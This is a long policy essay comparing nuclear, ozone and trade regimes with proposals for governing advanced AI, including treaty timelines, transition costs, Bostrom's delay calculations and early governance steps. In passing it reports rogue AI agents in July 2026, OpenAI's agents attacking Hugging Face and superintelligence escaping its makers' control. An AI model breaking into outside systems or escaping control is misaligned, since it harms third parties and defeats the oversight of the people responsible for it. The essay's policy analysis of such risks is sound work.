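Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted it to reveal both before deciding whether to continue negotiating. *Pravda* and Baruch each made a sound objection to the other side's plan. *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs for most of the transition, and Baruch answered that a country needed more than words before it gave up a winning weapon.

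The consultants saw this problem and left it to the diplomats. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* insisted that control of raw materials come first, but held that most of the remaining schedule would affect only whether countries accepted the plan, not whether it worked. It also reassured American readers that if the effort collapsed during the transition, the United States would at all times be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". That was a selling point in Washington, but it gave Moscow a reason to refuse, since the promised balance between countries would come only at the end. Dafoe's agenda also separates a design from its schedule, but in 1946 the schedule was a main point of disagreement between the two sides.

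In November, Stalin approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international control within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. One of his scientific advisers had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 30 December the commission adopted its report, including Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, and the Soviet veto in the Council stopped the plan from going further. Time's *Atomic Age* reported that even friends of the United States, including Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, disliked Washington's inflexibility. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

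### Would a better schedule have saved it?

The 1946 negotiations over international control of nuclear weapons probably could not have succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe call their failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe after sending their soldiers home. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet plants to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement would have required a very different history, such as one in which Stalin died in 1945 or the two powers had rough military parity.

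American officials also misjudged how long their atomic monopoly would last. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, senior government science advisers, thought other countries could catch up within about four years. The consultants expected the situation to change profoundly in five to twenty years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, doubted that the Soviet Union had the uranium or the industry, and one American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Officials who expected a long monopoly saw little reason to bargain it away.

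The episode is a warning for people who draft AI treaties in case of a crisis. The shock of 1945 produced a radical plan for nuclear control within ten months, and experts wrote most of it in weeks, so the lack of a finished text was not the obstacle. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about the lessons for AI, concludes that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. That fits what happened next, although partial enforcement began only a decade later.

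### Inspectors who looked only where they were told

President Eisenhower proposed a more modest body in his 1953 Atoms for Peace speech, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. It owned no mines and could not stop the great powers from building bombs. Its early inspections, or safeguards, covered only specific items that one country had supplied to another. Mayhew (2023) describes a system that grew in response both to threats that had already appeared and to threats that governments expected.

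The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in force from 1970, greatly extended the agency's work. France and China had tested bombs in the 1960s, and the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the number of nuclear states small. Countries without the bomb promised not to build one and accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material, including material they had produced themselves. The agency agreed on a model for these comprehensive safeguards in 1971, but its inspectors mostly checked material and sites that governments had declared.

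After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq, which had signed the treaty. Annual inspections of its declared facilities had detected almost nothing, according to a briefing for the US Congress (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017). Some of the secret work had gone on in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*.

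The IAEA inspectors who dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme had powers that no ordinary treaty gave them. Iraq had just lost a war, the Security Council could punish it, and other governments supplied satellite images. Over six years the agency carried out more than 1,000 inspections at over 200 sites. Even then, the IAEA recorded that Iraqi officials once held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days after it found important documents. Great powers are unlikely to accept inspections on those terms.

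Some of the reform needed no new treaty. According to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years*, the agency's governing board reaffirmed in 1992 that existing agreements had always covered undeclared material. Inspectors had therefore held part of the necessary authority for two decades but made little use of it. North Korea tested that authority in 1993, when it refused a special inspection and threatened to leave the treaty. The board's staff had meanwhile begun a reform called Programme 93+2, so named because they hoped to finish within two years of 1993. Measures that went beyond the existing agreements required a new text, the Model Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997. It gives inspectors more information and access to more places so they can look for what a government has not declared.

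Countries can choose whether to sign the protocol. At the end of 2024, 137 states had both comprehensive safeguards and the protocol in force, while 47 had only the safeguards, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. States can also stop applying the protocol, as Iran did in February 2021 after the United States had left the nuclear deal with Iran and other powers.

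Safeguards therefore grew in steps, but one of the largest steps followed a shock. That shock probably led to stronger safeguards because an agency already existed, with trained staff, a board that could vote and agreements to build on. In 1945 none of this existed, and the countries that would have had to submit to inspection included the two strongest in the world. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the IAEA is a model for monitoring regional powers and that great powers have never accepted anything as invasive. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers let inspectors into only the civilian sites they choose.

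### A treaty designed to tighten

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments signed a framework agreement in Vienna in March 1985 that committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and took effect in January 1989.

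The first version of the Montreal Protocol required richer countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. But it also required regular scientific reviews, and it let members tighten the limits on substances already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote that bound even those who voted against. Adding a new substance still required an amendment, which each country had to ratify. In London in June 1990, members voted to phase out CFCs entirely by 2000 and adopted an amendment adding other chemicals. The phase-out took effect after about eight months, and the amendment after about 25. In 1992 members brought the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996.

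That difference would matter even more for a training threshold. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the computing power needed for a given capability halves in eight months and falls about tenfold in 25 months. Under the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, any lasting change needs American and Chinese consent. Neither country would easily accept Montreal's rule, under which a group of smaller states could outvote it.

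The ozone regime also came about through both steps and a shock, the discovery of the ozone hole. When governments signed in Montreal, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole, so negotiators did not base the cuts on it, though it surely made people more worried. Proof came soon afterwards and helped justify the London decision. Members could act on bad news within months because they already had a procedure for tightening the rules.

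Protecting the ozone layer was also an easier problem. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986. Substitutes were being developed, and CFCs were not central to any country's defence.

### A trade agreement that outlived the plan for a better one

After the Second World War, governments planned an International Trade Organization with broad powers over tariffs, employment and investment. While they were still negotiating its charter, 23 countries agreed to cut tariffs under a provisional arrangement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). They negotiated the cuts between April and October 1947 and began applying the agreement in January 1948. The US Congress would not approve the planned organisation, and Truman gave up seeking its approval in 1950. The organisation therefore never opened, and the provisional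 GATT remained in place for 47 years.

GATT grew through rounds of negotiation, but a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, because rulings needed everyone's consent. GATT also had few rules on services and patents, which had become a big part of trade. By the 1980s the United States was imposing penalties on its own authority, and many other governments wanted rules that would restrain it. A new round began in September 1986 and produced the World Trade Organization (WTO), which opened in January 1995. A WTO ruling stood unless every member agreed to reject it.

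No sudden crisis prompted the move from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) to the World Trade Organization. Existing GATT members had a strong reason to join because the United States and the European Community left the old agreement, so a country that refused the new package risked losing its rights in the two biggest markets. The new organization's stronger court did not last. The United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and since December 2019 a losing country has been able to stall a case by appealing to a body that lacks the judges to hear it.

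### What made it safe to go first

Under the Baruch Plan, either one great power had to reveal its secrets first or the other had to give up its bombs first, and neither had any protection if the plan stopped halfway. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this problem by letting the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. The other countries agreed not to acquire any, an option most had not yet developed. In return they got help with civilian nuclear power, inspections of their neighbours, and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament in good faith, though all five still have nuclear weapons more than half a century later.

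The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least 11 countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it, so no government had to cut its consumption alone. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. GATT's members lowered their tariffs at the same time and could raise them again if a partner broke its promise, so a country that went first by mistake lost some sales only temporarily.

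The same devices would protect the parties to an AI treaty unequally. A condition like Montreal's would protect whichever country signed first, since a cap on training could take effect only once the United States and China had both ratified it. It would give less protection against the risks of disclosure. Even if both countries had to declare all their AI chips on the same day, China might have to reveal smuggled chips and hidden data centres, much as the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium, while the United States would mostly confirm a well-known lead. If the deal then collapsed, Washington could use China's declaration to tighten its export controls.

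GATT's remedy would also be weaker, because a developer that has stopped training for two years cannot get those years back, whereas a government can restore a tariff in a day. The loss would be small if the other side had also stopped, but could be decisive if it had cheated. A promise to renegotiate, like Intelsat's, would have the same weakness.

### Years needed and years available

The table below compares the stages that produced working rules. The last column adds the length of each stage to September 2026, when the United States and China agreed on their incident channel.

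| Change | Start | Rules in place | Time taken | Same pace from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | UN commission agreed, December 1945 | Never | Failed in just over a year | |
| Ozone limits | Vienna framework, March 1985 | Montreal Protocol in force, January 1989 | 3 years 9 months | Mid-2030 |
| Stronger nuclear inspections | Discovery in Iraq, 1991 | Model text approved, May 1997 | About 6 years | 2032 |
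| New trade organisation | Negotiating round opens, September 1986 | WTO opens, January 1995 | 8 years 3 months | End of 2034 |
| Non-proliferation | IAEA founded, July 1957 | Treaty in force, March 1970 | 12 years 7 months | Spring 2039 |

The starting points for these timelines are debatable. The ozone regime took more than 14 years if one counts from the chemists' warning in 1974. Getting from the first GATT to the WTO took 47 years, and a process of that length starting in 2026 would end in 2073. The 1997 model text for nuclear inspections was only an offer to states. Two and a half years later, the IAEA board had approved 46 individual protocols, some of which were not yet in force.

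Scher and colleagues cite independent experts who give even odds that AI will automate AI research by dates ranging from 2028 to 2033. They think such AI could lead to substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. AI researchers gave slower forecasts in a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace. Among the 2,778 respondents, the combined forecast was even odds by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. That is a harder test than automating AI research, and the survey predates three years of rapid progress.

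On the fastest of these forecasts, even the ozone timetable would be about two years too slow. If the 2033 forecast is right, a treaty that moved at the ozone pace would have been in force for a few years by then, and one that moved at the pace of the nuclear inspection reform would barely be ready. The trade and non-proliferation timetables fit only the slow forecast. GATT itself is an exception, since its members began applying the rules nine months after talks opened. But they were cutting tariffs by agreed amounts, which customs officers already knew how to do.

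A government that accepts the slow forecast has time for a gradual approach but may feel little need to start, as happened in 1946, when the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons. If the fast forecast is right, a gradual approach alone probably cannot finish in time. The remaining hope is that a shock comes after early steps have created inspectors and procedures. The rogue agents of July 2026 were perhaps a small shock of this kind, but governments had almost nothing in place to strengthen.

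### What a handful of cases can support

The failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan shows that even a terrible shock does not guarantee international control, and the WTO shows that governments sometimes tighten rules without a disaster. But we cannot tell from these four cases how often either route succeeds. Even if they had been picked at random, three successes in four would fit a true success rate anywhere between about 19 and 99 per cent. They are instead famous examples, and regimes that last get more attention than talks that failed. The two nuclear cases are also not independent, because the designers of the IAEA had watched the Baruch Plan fail.

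Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as a single case whose outcome might have changed with one different decision, so they focus less on its failure than on how the participants reasoned and reacted. They also note that, unlike nuclear technology at the time, AI is developed mainly by private companies, and that it has much greater economic value, would be harder to inspect, and has no obvious plateau in its strategic value. On the other hand, they thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other and had less directly opposed interests than Truman's America and Stalin's Soviet Union.

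No leading power in these cases gave up a military advantage it believed to be decisive. This is the largest gap in the evidence, and it concerns the point that matters most for a halt. The nuclear powers kept their bombs, and the governments that limited CFCs and tariffs were not giving up a weapon.

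## What would the transition cost, and who would bear it?

A regime for governing AI would have a running cost and a separate transition cost, and most proposals cover the first much more fully than the second. Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in September 1967 shows the difference. Driving on the right costs no more than driving on the left, but the country had to pay for new signs and new buses to make the change, and it would have been very dangerous if only some drivers had switched.

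### Living under limits

Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would halt large training runs worldwide, list the treaty's drawbacks but don't estimate their size. They concede that the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, that industry and financial markets would lose money, and that the United States would give up its lead. They also accept that inspections might leak sensitive information and that the treaty would create some routes to authoritarian rule.

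The forgone capabilities are those of general systems more capable than today's, since existing models and research on specific applications would stay legal.

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77 per cent more than in 2025. Much of it goes into AI data centres, which would keep some of their value under a halt because they could still serve existing models. If a halt cut the value of that year's spending by a quarter, an invented figure, the owners would lose about $180 billion. The loss on hardware would be limited because chips wear out or become outdated within a few years anyway. Shareholders could lose far more, because share prices include profits that investors expect from models the treaty would forbid.

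Monitoring data centres would be intrusive, but other industries already operate under something similar. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector on site. The limits on researchers would go further, because member governments would have to stop people from funding, publishing or even teaching prohibited research. The precedent is the American law on nuclear secrets, and no court has settled whether that law violates free speech. The government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works, before the Supreme Court could rule. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

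The United States would still have its models and chips when the treaty took effect, but it could no longer use them to extend its lead. For someone who shares Trump's view of the race, that is probably the largest loss in the transition, but it is a small one for someone who expects any superintelligence to escape its makers' control.

Scher and colleagues answer the worry about authoritarian rule by arguing that the present course is far more dangerous, because a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the system obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in existence, and nobody might be able to remove them. They argue that a halt would give governments time to prepare, and that narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries could limit abuse of the treaty's own mechanisms.

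This reply has force, mainly against critics who are optimistic about alignment and afraid of surveillance. It should persuade Scher and colleagues less, because superintelligence can make someone a dictator only if it obeys that person, and they doubt that developers will learn how to make it obey in time. They think the present course is more likely to end in extinction. Even for the critics, the comparison depends on how long the halt lasts, since officials have more opportunities to misuse emergency powers over thirty years than over three.

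### Getting there

A deadline would give developers a reason to hurry. Because the draft treaty would leave existing models in use, a company that finished training a large model a day before the deadline would have one its competitors could not legally match. The Montreal Protocol entered into force 16 months after its adoption. In that time, 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some 4,000 times the draft treaty's limit.

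Nuclear testing offers a precedent for a rush before limits take effect. The United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in September and October 1958, just before a moratorium began. Negotiators could weaken the incentive to rush by announcing early that the limits will also cover models trained after the talks opened.

Governments might also use the negotiations to hide AI facilities. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run facilities probably don't exist yet, but that this may change as governments recognise what superintelligence could mean for them. Serious treaty talks would help them recognise it. The draft's timetable registers the biggest clusters first, which gives states more time to conceal the rest. Iraq's secret nuclear work shows that a determined government can conceal facilities, though Iraq did not have to hide the electricity use of a large data centre.

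Some developers would move instead. Chinese companies already use foreign data centres to rent chips they can't import, so AI work does cross borders when rules differ. The draft's ban on selling chips to outsiders would discourage such moves, but a country that already had a large stock of chips could profit by staying out for a few years.

Inspections would put secrets at risk. To protect them, the draft bars inspectors from taking storage devices away and lets sensitive sites rely more on automated monitoring. But the United States and China would receive everything the treaty's technical body learned, so a British or Indian company's confidential declarations could go to two foreign governments. Scher and colleagues point out that International Atomic Energy Agency staff face criminal penalties for leaks. However, American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the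 UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

Enforcement could start a war, since the draft permits force against a suspected project. We have no past case from which to estimate the probability, but even a low probability would matter. If enforcement added a 1 per cent chance of a war that killed two billion people, the expected loss would be 20 million lives.

The last danger is that the world builds only part of a regime. Careful developers would then obey rules that reckless ones ignored, which would give the reckless ones an advantage. OpenAI's pauses in training during 2026 were a small example, because they bound only OpenAI. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) includes this danger among fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For instance, an exemption for national security might push AI work into the military,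 where there would be less public oversight. If chips and algorithms kept improving while training stopped, the end of the pause could bring a sudden and dangerous jump in capabilities. The paper gives no data for the list, but most items are plausible.

He also worries that a temporary halt would never end. Governments might keep postponing the launch of superintelligence, the way a swimmer keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people in charge would usually be neither very old nor very ill, so waiting would suit them. By the time they were old, younger officials with the same preference might have replaced them.

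These dangers depend on who does the pausing. A leading company that uses its lead to work on safety needs no inspectors, and its pause ends when a rival catches up. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive but thinks current leads are only a few months. A moratorium by one government could last longer, but with a greater risk of bureaucracy and military exemptions. A worldwide ban could end those exemptions, but it would stop development in every country, which makes a permanent halt more likely.

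### The price of a year's delay

Suppose advanced AI would cure disease and ageing if it went well. People it could have saved would then die during every year of delay. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, in a world whose population the United Nations estimated at about 8.2 billion in 2024.

If a delay lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it saves

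0.01 × 8.2 billion = 82 million expected lives.

If AI would have prevented all 62 million deaths a year, the delay breaks even at

82 / 62 ≈ 1.3 years.

So a one-year delay that achieved this reduction would be worth it for people now alive, but a two-year delay would not. The longest worthwhile delay is proportional to the reduction in risk, so a delay that cut the risk by ten points could last about 13 years. But it also depends on assumptions about AI and about whose lives count.

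| Assumption | One percentage point less risk saves | A year of delay costs | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 82 million lives | 62 million lives | 1.3 years |
| AI would prevent half of all deaths | 82 million lives | 31 million lives | 2.6 years |
| AI would give each person it saved ten more years | 3.3 billion years of life | 620 million years of life | 5.3 years |
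| AI would prevent every death, and 100 billion future people count equally | 1.08 billion lives | 62 million lives | 17 years |
| The same, but other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction that AI would remove | 1.08 billion lives | 170 million lives | 6.4 years |

The third row uses years of life because most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would also kill children. It assumes the average person alive today has 40 years left. If AI could postpone the deaths of old people by only a decade, a year of delay would do much less harm than the first row suggests.

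Counting future generations makes long delays easier to justify, but waiting also puts those generations at risk if other dangers, such as an engineered pandemic, could cause extinction in the meantime. If those dangers carry a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, reducing AI risk by one percentage point can't justify a delay of more than ten years, however many future people one counts. *A simple model of AI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) weighs these two kinds of extinction risk against each other and finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent from AI could be a rational gamble for humanity. It also warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more.

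None of this shows that a delay would reduce the risk. On the first assumption, a year's delay without progress in safety research would lead to 62 million deaths and save nobody. The calculation should also include the dangers of the transition itself. If a treaty lowered the risk by one percentage point but secret projects raised it by half a point, the break-even delay would fall from 1.3 years to about eight months.

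### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom makes a much fuller calculation of this kind. He objects to comparing superintelligence to Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette is safe. He compares humanity to a heart patient who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it, and who has to decide when to have it.

His first model ignores timing. People have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

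(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever x is below about 97 per cent. The huge number of extra years drives this result. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

The next model asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate afterwards, p the initial risk of catastrophe, and r the continuous rate at which that risk declines. The best delay in years is

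t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With Bostrom's values of 1/40 for m₀ and 1/1,400 for m₁, it gives these delays:

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
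| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is usually pointless if risk falls very slowly, and a long wait is unnecessary if it falls very fast. The formula also implies a fixed level of acceptable risk for each rate of progress. When risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has dropped to about 19 per cent, however high it was at the start.

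That tolerance comes partly from a simplification. Bostrom's death rate of one in forty would mean 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. He chose it to match an average of 40 remaining years of life, but most of those deaths will come later, when people are old. With the actual rate of about 0.76 per cent, an initial risk of 20 per cent that fell by 10 per cent a year would justify waiting about 11 years instead of eight months. Eleven years is too long, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, so the right wait is probably between the two. Bostrom keeps one in forty as the baseline in his later models, so they also tend to exaggerate the harm of a short wait.

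In the later models, valuing the distant future less generally makes people more willing to wait, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. Aversion to risk also makes them more willing to wait, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom also supposes that safety research speeds up once developers have a system ready to study. In that case the best policy, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing the system widely.

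This conflicts with the draft treaty, which would stop training well before that point. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, so a plan to pause at the last moment may act too late. Bostrom's late pause saves more patients if developers can recognise the right moment and contain what they have built. If they can't, they will have given up the years of preparation and gained nothing from the pause.

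In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom classes Bostrom's paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The description fits much of the modelling, although Bostrom says that his results don't by themselves support any policy. His main restriction is to count only people now alive. In a note at the start of the edition posted on an online forum, he says he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk but set it aside for length. A reply in the forum discussion, apparently from Bostrom, suggests that concern for existing people may be one component of a more complex ethics. Most governments care more about living voters than about people who may exist in a thousand years, so the calculation is relevant to what they might accept. It is a poor guide for anyone who thinks the loss of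 all future generations is the worst thing about extinction.

### Who pays, and who gets something back

Chip makers would lose under the draft treaty, which bans the design of more efficient AI chips and allows the United States and China to cap production. The compensation Scher and colleagues describe would go mostly to people who already own chips. Governments could buy the chips, or offer subsidised electricity to owners who moved them into monitored buildings. They would also buy broken chips, at a lower price, so that nobody repaired them in secret.

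Chip makers would fare better under the single project. In Forethought's plan, MacAskill wants suppliers to stop selling to countries that break the rules, but he expects a massive rise in demand from the project to make up for the lost sales. Governments could also promise to buy a very large number of chips at a future date, which would make it safer for Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to expand.

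Laboratories would lose their main business, building better models. The American government would have to pay for any data centres it took over. Most would stay in private hands, though, and American courts often refuse to compensate owners when a rule merely makes their property less valuable. Companies would therefore have good reason to demand a settlement before Congress voted. In MacAskill's plan, the laboratories that won contracts from the project would do well, while the others could at most invest in the project.

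Paying the researchers would be comparatively cheap. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work so they would not sell their skills. Supporting the leading AI companies' roughly 5,000 technical staff at a generous $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year. That is less than 1 per cent of the four companies' planned capital spending for 2026. The support would also remove one motive for joining a secret project.

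Countries that stayed outside the draft treaty would lose access to AI chips, and members would need permission to sell them any other chips made with 28-nanometre or newer processes, including those in modern phones. This could badly hurt a poor country that had no interest in superintelligence but whose government was slow to sign. Joining would cost it little money, since the United States and China would fund the treaty organisation's regular budget. In MacAskill's plan, outsiders who obeyed the rules would get some compensation through their share of the project's equity.

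Patients are the hardest group to compensate. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than comfortable young people do, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, that is a further reason for speed. Bostrom rejects the objection that a person who has reached seventy has already had a full life. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health.

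A fund that pays out after superintelligence arrives can't help patients who die before then, so they would need help during the halt. The draft treaty would provide some by exempting medical AI from its limits, and governments could also spend more on ordinary medical research.

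## Which early steps make sense while the destination is unsettled?

Governments would have to bear some of these costs before they know which regime they will adopt, so they can waste less by starting with steps that several regimes would need. For example, a government undecided between a worldwide cap on training and a single international project would want to know where the AI chips are in either case. Such a step also eases Gaus's choice between a nearby improvement and a distant ideal, because it can serve both.

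Some invented numbers show when this approach pays. Suppose a general step is worth 3 whichever end state governments eventually choose. A specialised step is worth 8 if they choose the end state it suits, and −2 if they choose another, because it then gets in the way. If p is the chance that they choose the one it suits, the specialised step is better only if

8p − 2(1 − p) > 3,

which means that p must exceed 0.5. If four end states are equally likely, the specialised step is worth only 0.5 on average. Someone who is sure of the destination will reasonably find the general step too timid.

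### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, turn this reasoning into a strategy. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, and they want governments to hold back from restrictive regulation now while building the ability to regulate well later. They make four assumptions about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did:

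- there is a real possibility that it arrives within ten years;
- nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it;
- governments will have to oversee a technology with such large military uses;
- building the capacity to oversee it takes years.

A shorter version of the argument in Bullock (2026) asks readers to accept only that advanced AI could possibly arrive within about fifteen years. The fourth assumption matters most, because a government could wait until the danger was obvious if it could hire experts, set up secure testing and pass good laws in a month.

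They advise restraint because governments are bad at predicting technology and rules are hard to remove. The United States passed a law on home audio taping in 1992, and personal computers made most of it obsolete almost immediately.

Winter and Bullock's proposal is "radical" in its spending: governments would put almost unlimited money and effort into preparation, even if there were a 95 per cent chance of wasting it. A $10 billion programme with a 5 per cent chance of mattering would break even by saving $200 billion, less than 1 per cent of a year's American output, when it did matter. But this calculation leaves out the chance of harm. If the programme also had a 5 per cent chance of doing $200 billion of damage, for instance by giving a would-be autocrat a useful tool, its expected benefit would be zero even before subtracting its cost.

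Winter and Bullock take that danger seriously enough to leave wider emergency powers off their list. They point to a dispute in which, as they read it, the American Department of War used powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Their list contains these measures:

- Developers report safety tests and security measures confidentially to a federal agency, and publish what is less sensitive. A rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.
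- Auditors then check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.
- Employees can report a serious danger to the government even if nobody has broken a law. California's AI law protects only staff whose job involves catastrophic risks.
- An agency, which can act faster than a legislature, defines which models the rules cover. A Californian bill of 2024, which the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base apparently cost less than $6 million for the final training run.
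- Some rules take effect only after a stated trigger.
- Congress gives the federal testing centre, CAISI, a permanent legal basis and more money. Its British counterpart has about ten times its funding.
- Governments set security standards for laboratories and make federal contracts depend on them.
- Governments hire more experts than they need today, and perhaps keep a reserve corps of outside specialists for emergencies.
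- Congress leaves state AI laws alone until it has federal rules to replace them. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing such laws.

None of these preparations stops anyone from building anything, so they are easier to pass. But Winter and Bullock are vague about when preparation should end. They say that stronger regulation may become necessary once transformative AI is imminent and dire risks are appearing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face three months after the essay came out, and a government could not tell from the strategy whether that was the time for stronger regulation. A reader of Bullock's version also saw this question of timing as the harder problem. Rules that take effect after a specified event could help if legislators wrote them for this purpose. For example, a law could require licensing to begin once a developer's agents have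 broken into outside computers twice.

### Three lists compared

Emery-Xu and colleagues looked for steps that would bring large benefits whether the eventual regime is non-proliferation, verified limits or an international monopoly. They suggest investigating what existing institutions could do, and how broad regimes develop from talks between two powers or within small clubs. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, which sets standards against money laundering, began within the G7 group of rich countries and had 40 members by 2024.

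They also want research on ways to monitor advanced chips, along with "know-your-customer" rules that make chip sellers check who their buyers are. These measures would make breakout harder and let later inspections be less intrusive.

In an appendix, Scher and colleagues list measures that could begin at once. Abroad, they want governments to track chips, set up hotlines between American and Chinese officials, and share the locations of large data centres. They also want the United States to work with China on testing standards for open models that might help someone make biological weapons. At home, they want confidential reports from laboratories, a government team that assesses models, and rehearsed plans for incidents. They also call for funding for pilot inspections that use satellite data, and ask governments not to build secret data centres.

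| Measure | Winter and Bullock | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin international cooperation in a small group | Yes, with close allies | Yes, between two powers or in a club | Yes, including with China |
| Confidential reports from developers | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Government experts who test models | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Better security at laboratories | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
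| Chip tracking and research on verification | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Not listed | In the draft treaty only |
| Export controls | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

Only the first measure is on all three lists, and it means something different on each. The overlap between Winter and Bullock's list and the one from Scher and colleagues is more informative. Winter and Bullock consider a treaty against frontier development a bad idea, while Scher and colleagues drafted one, but both groups want reports, experts, tests and security. If people who disagree about the destination want the same step, it probably doesn't commit anyone to a particular destination. However, all three lists come from people who think AI may transform the world, so their agreement should not persuade anyone who doubts that.

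Oddly, chip tracking is missing from a strategy meant to keep as many options open as possible. A government that doesn't know where the chips are has largely lost the option of limiting their use.

### Seven steps and four end states

The judgements in the table below are rough, and they assume that governments carry out each step competently.

| Step | Single project | Compute regime | Regulated private competition | Network of overlapping bodies |
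|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Helps: exposes large rival runs | Helps: inspectors need a starting count | Helps: shows which firms can train large models | Neutral: most of the bodies need no chip data |
| Incident reporting | Helps: the project learns from earlier failures | Helps: shows where limits are too loose | Helps: regulators can correct their rules | Helps: gives separate bodies the same facts |
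| US-China channel | Helps: members can reassure China if it stays outside | Helps: the two governments would have to run the regime together | Neutral: domestic regulators can work without it | Helps: adds a link between rivals |
| Outside audits | Helps: trains people who could check the project | Helps: trains people who could check permitted runs | Helps: tests companies' own claims | Helps: puts shared standards to use |
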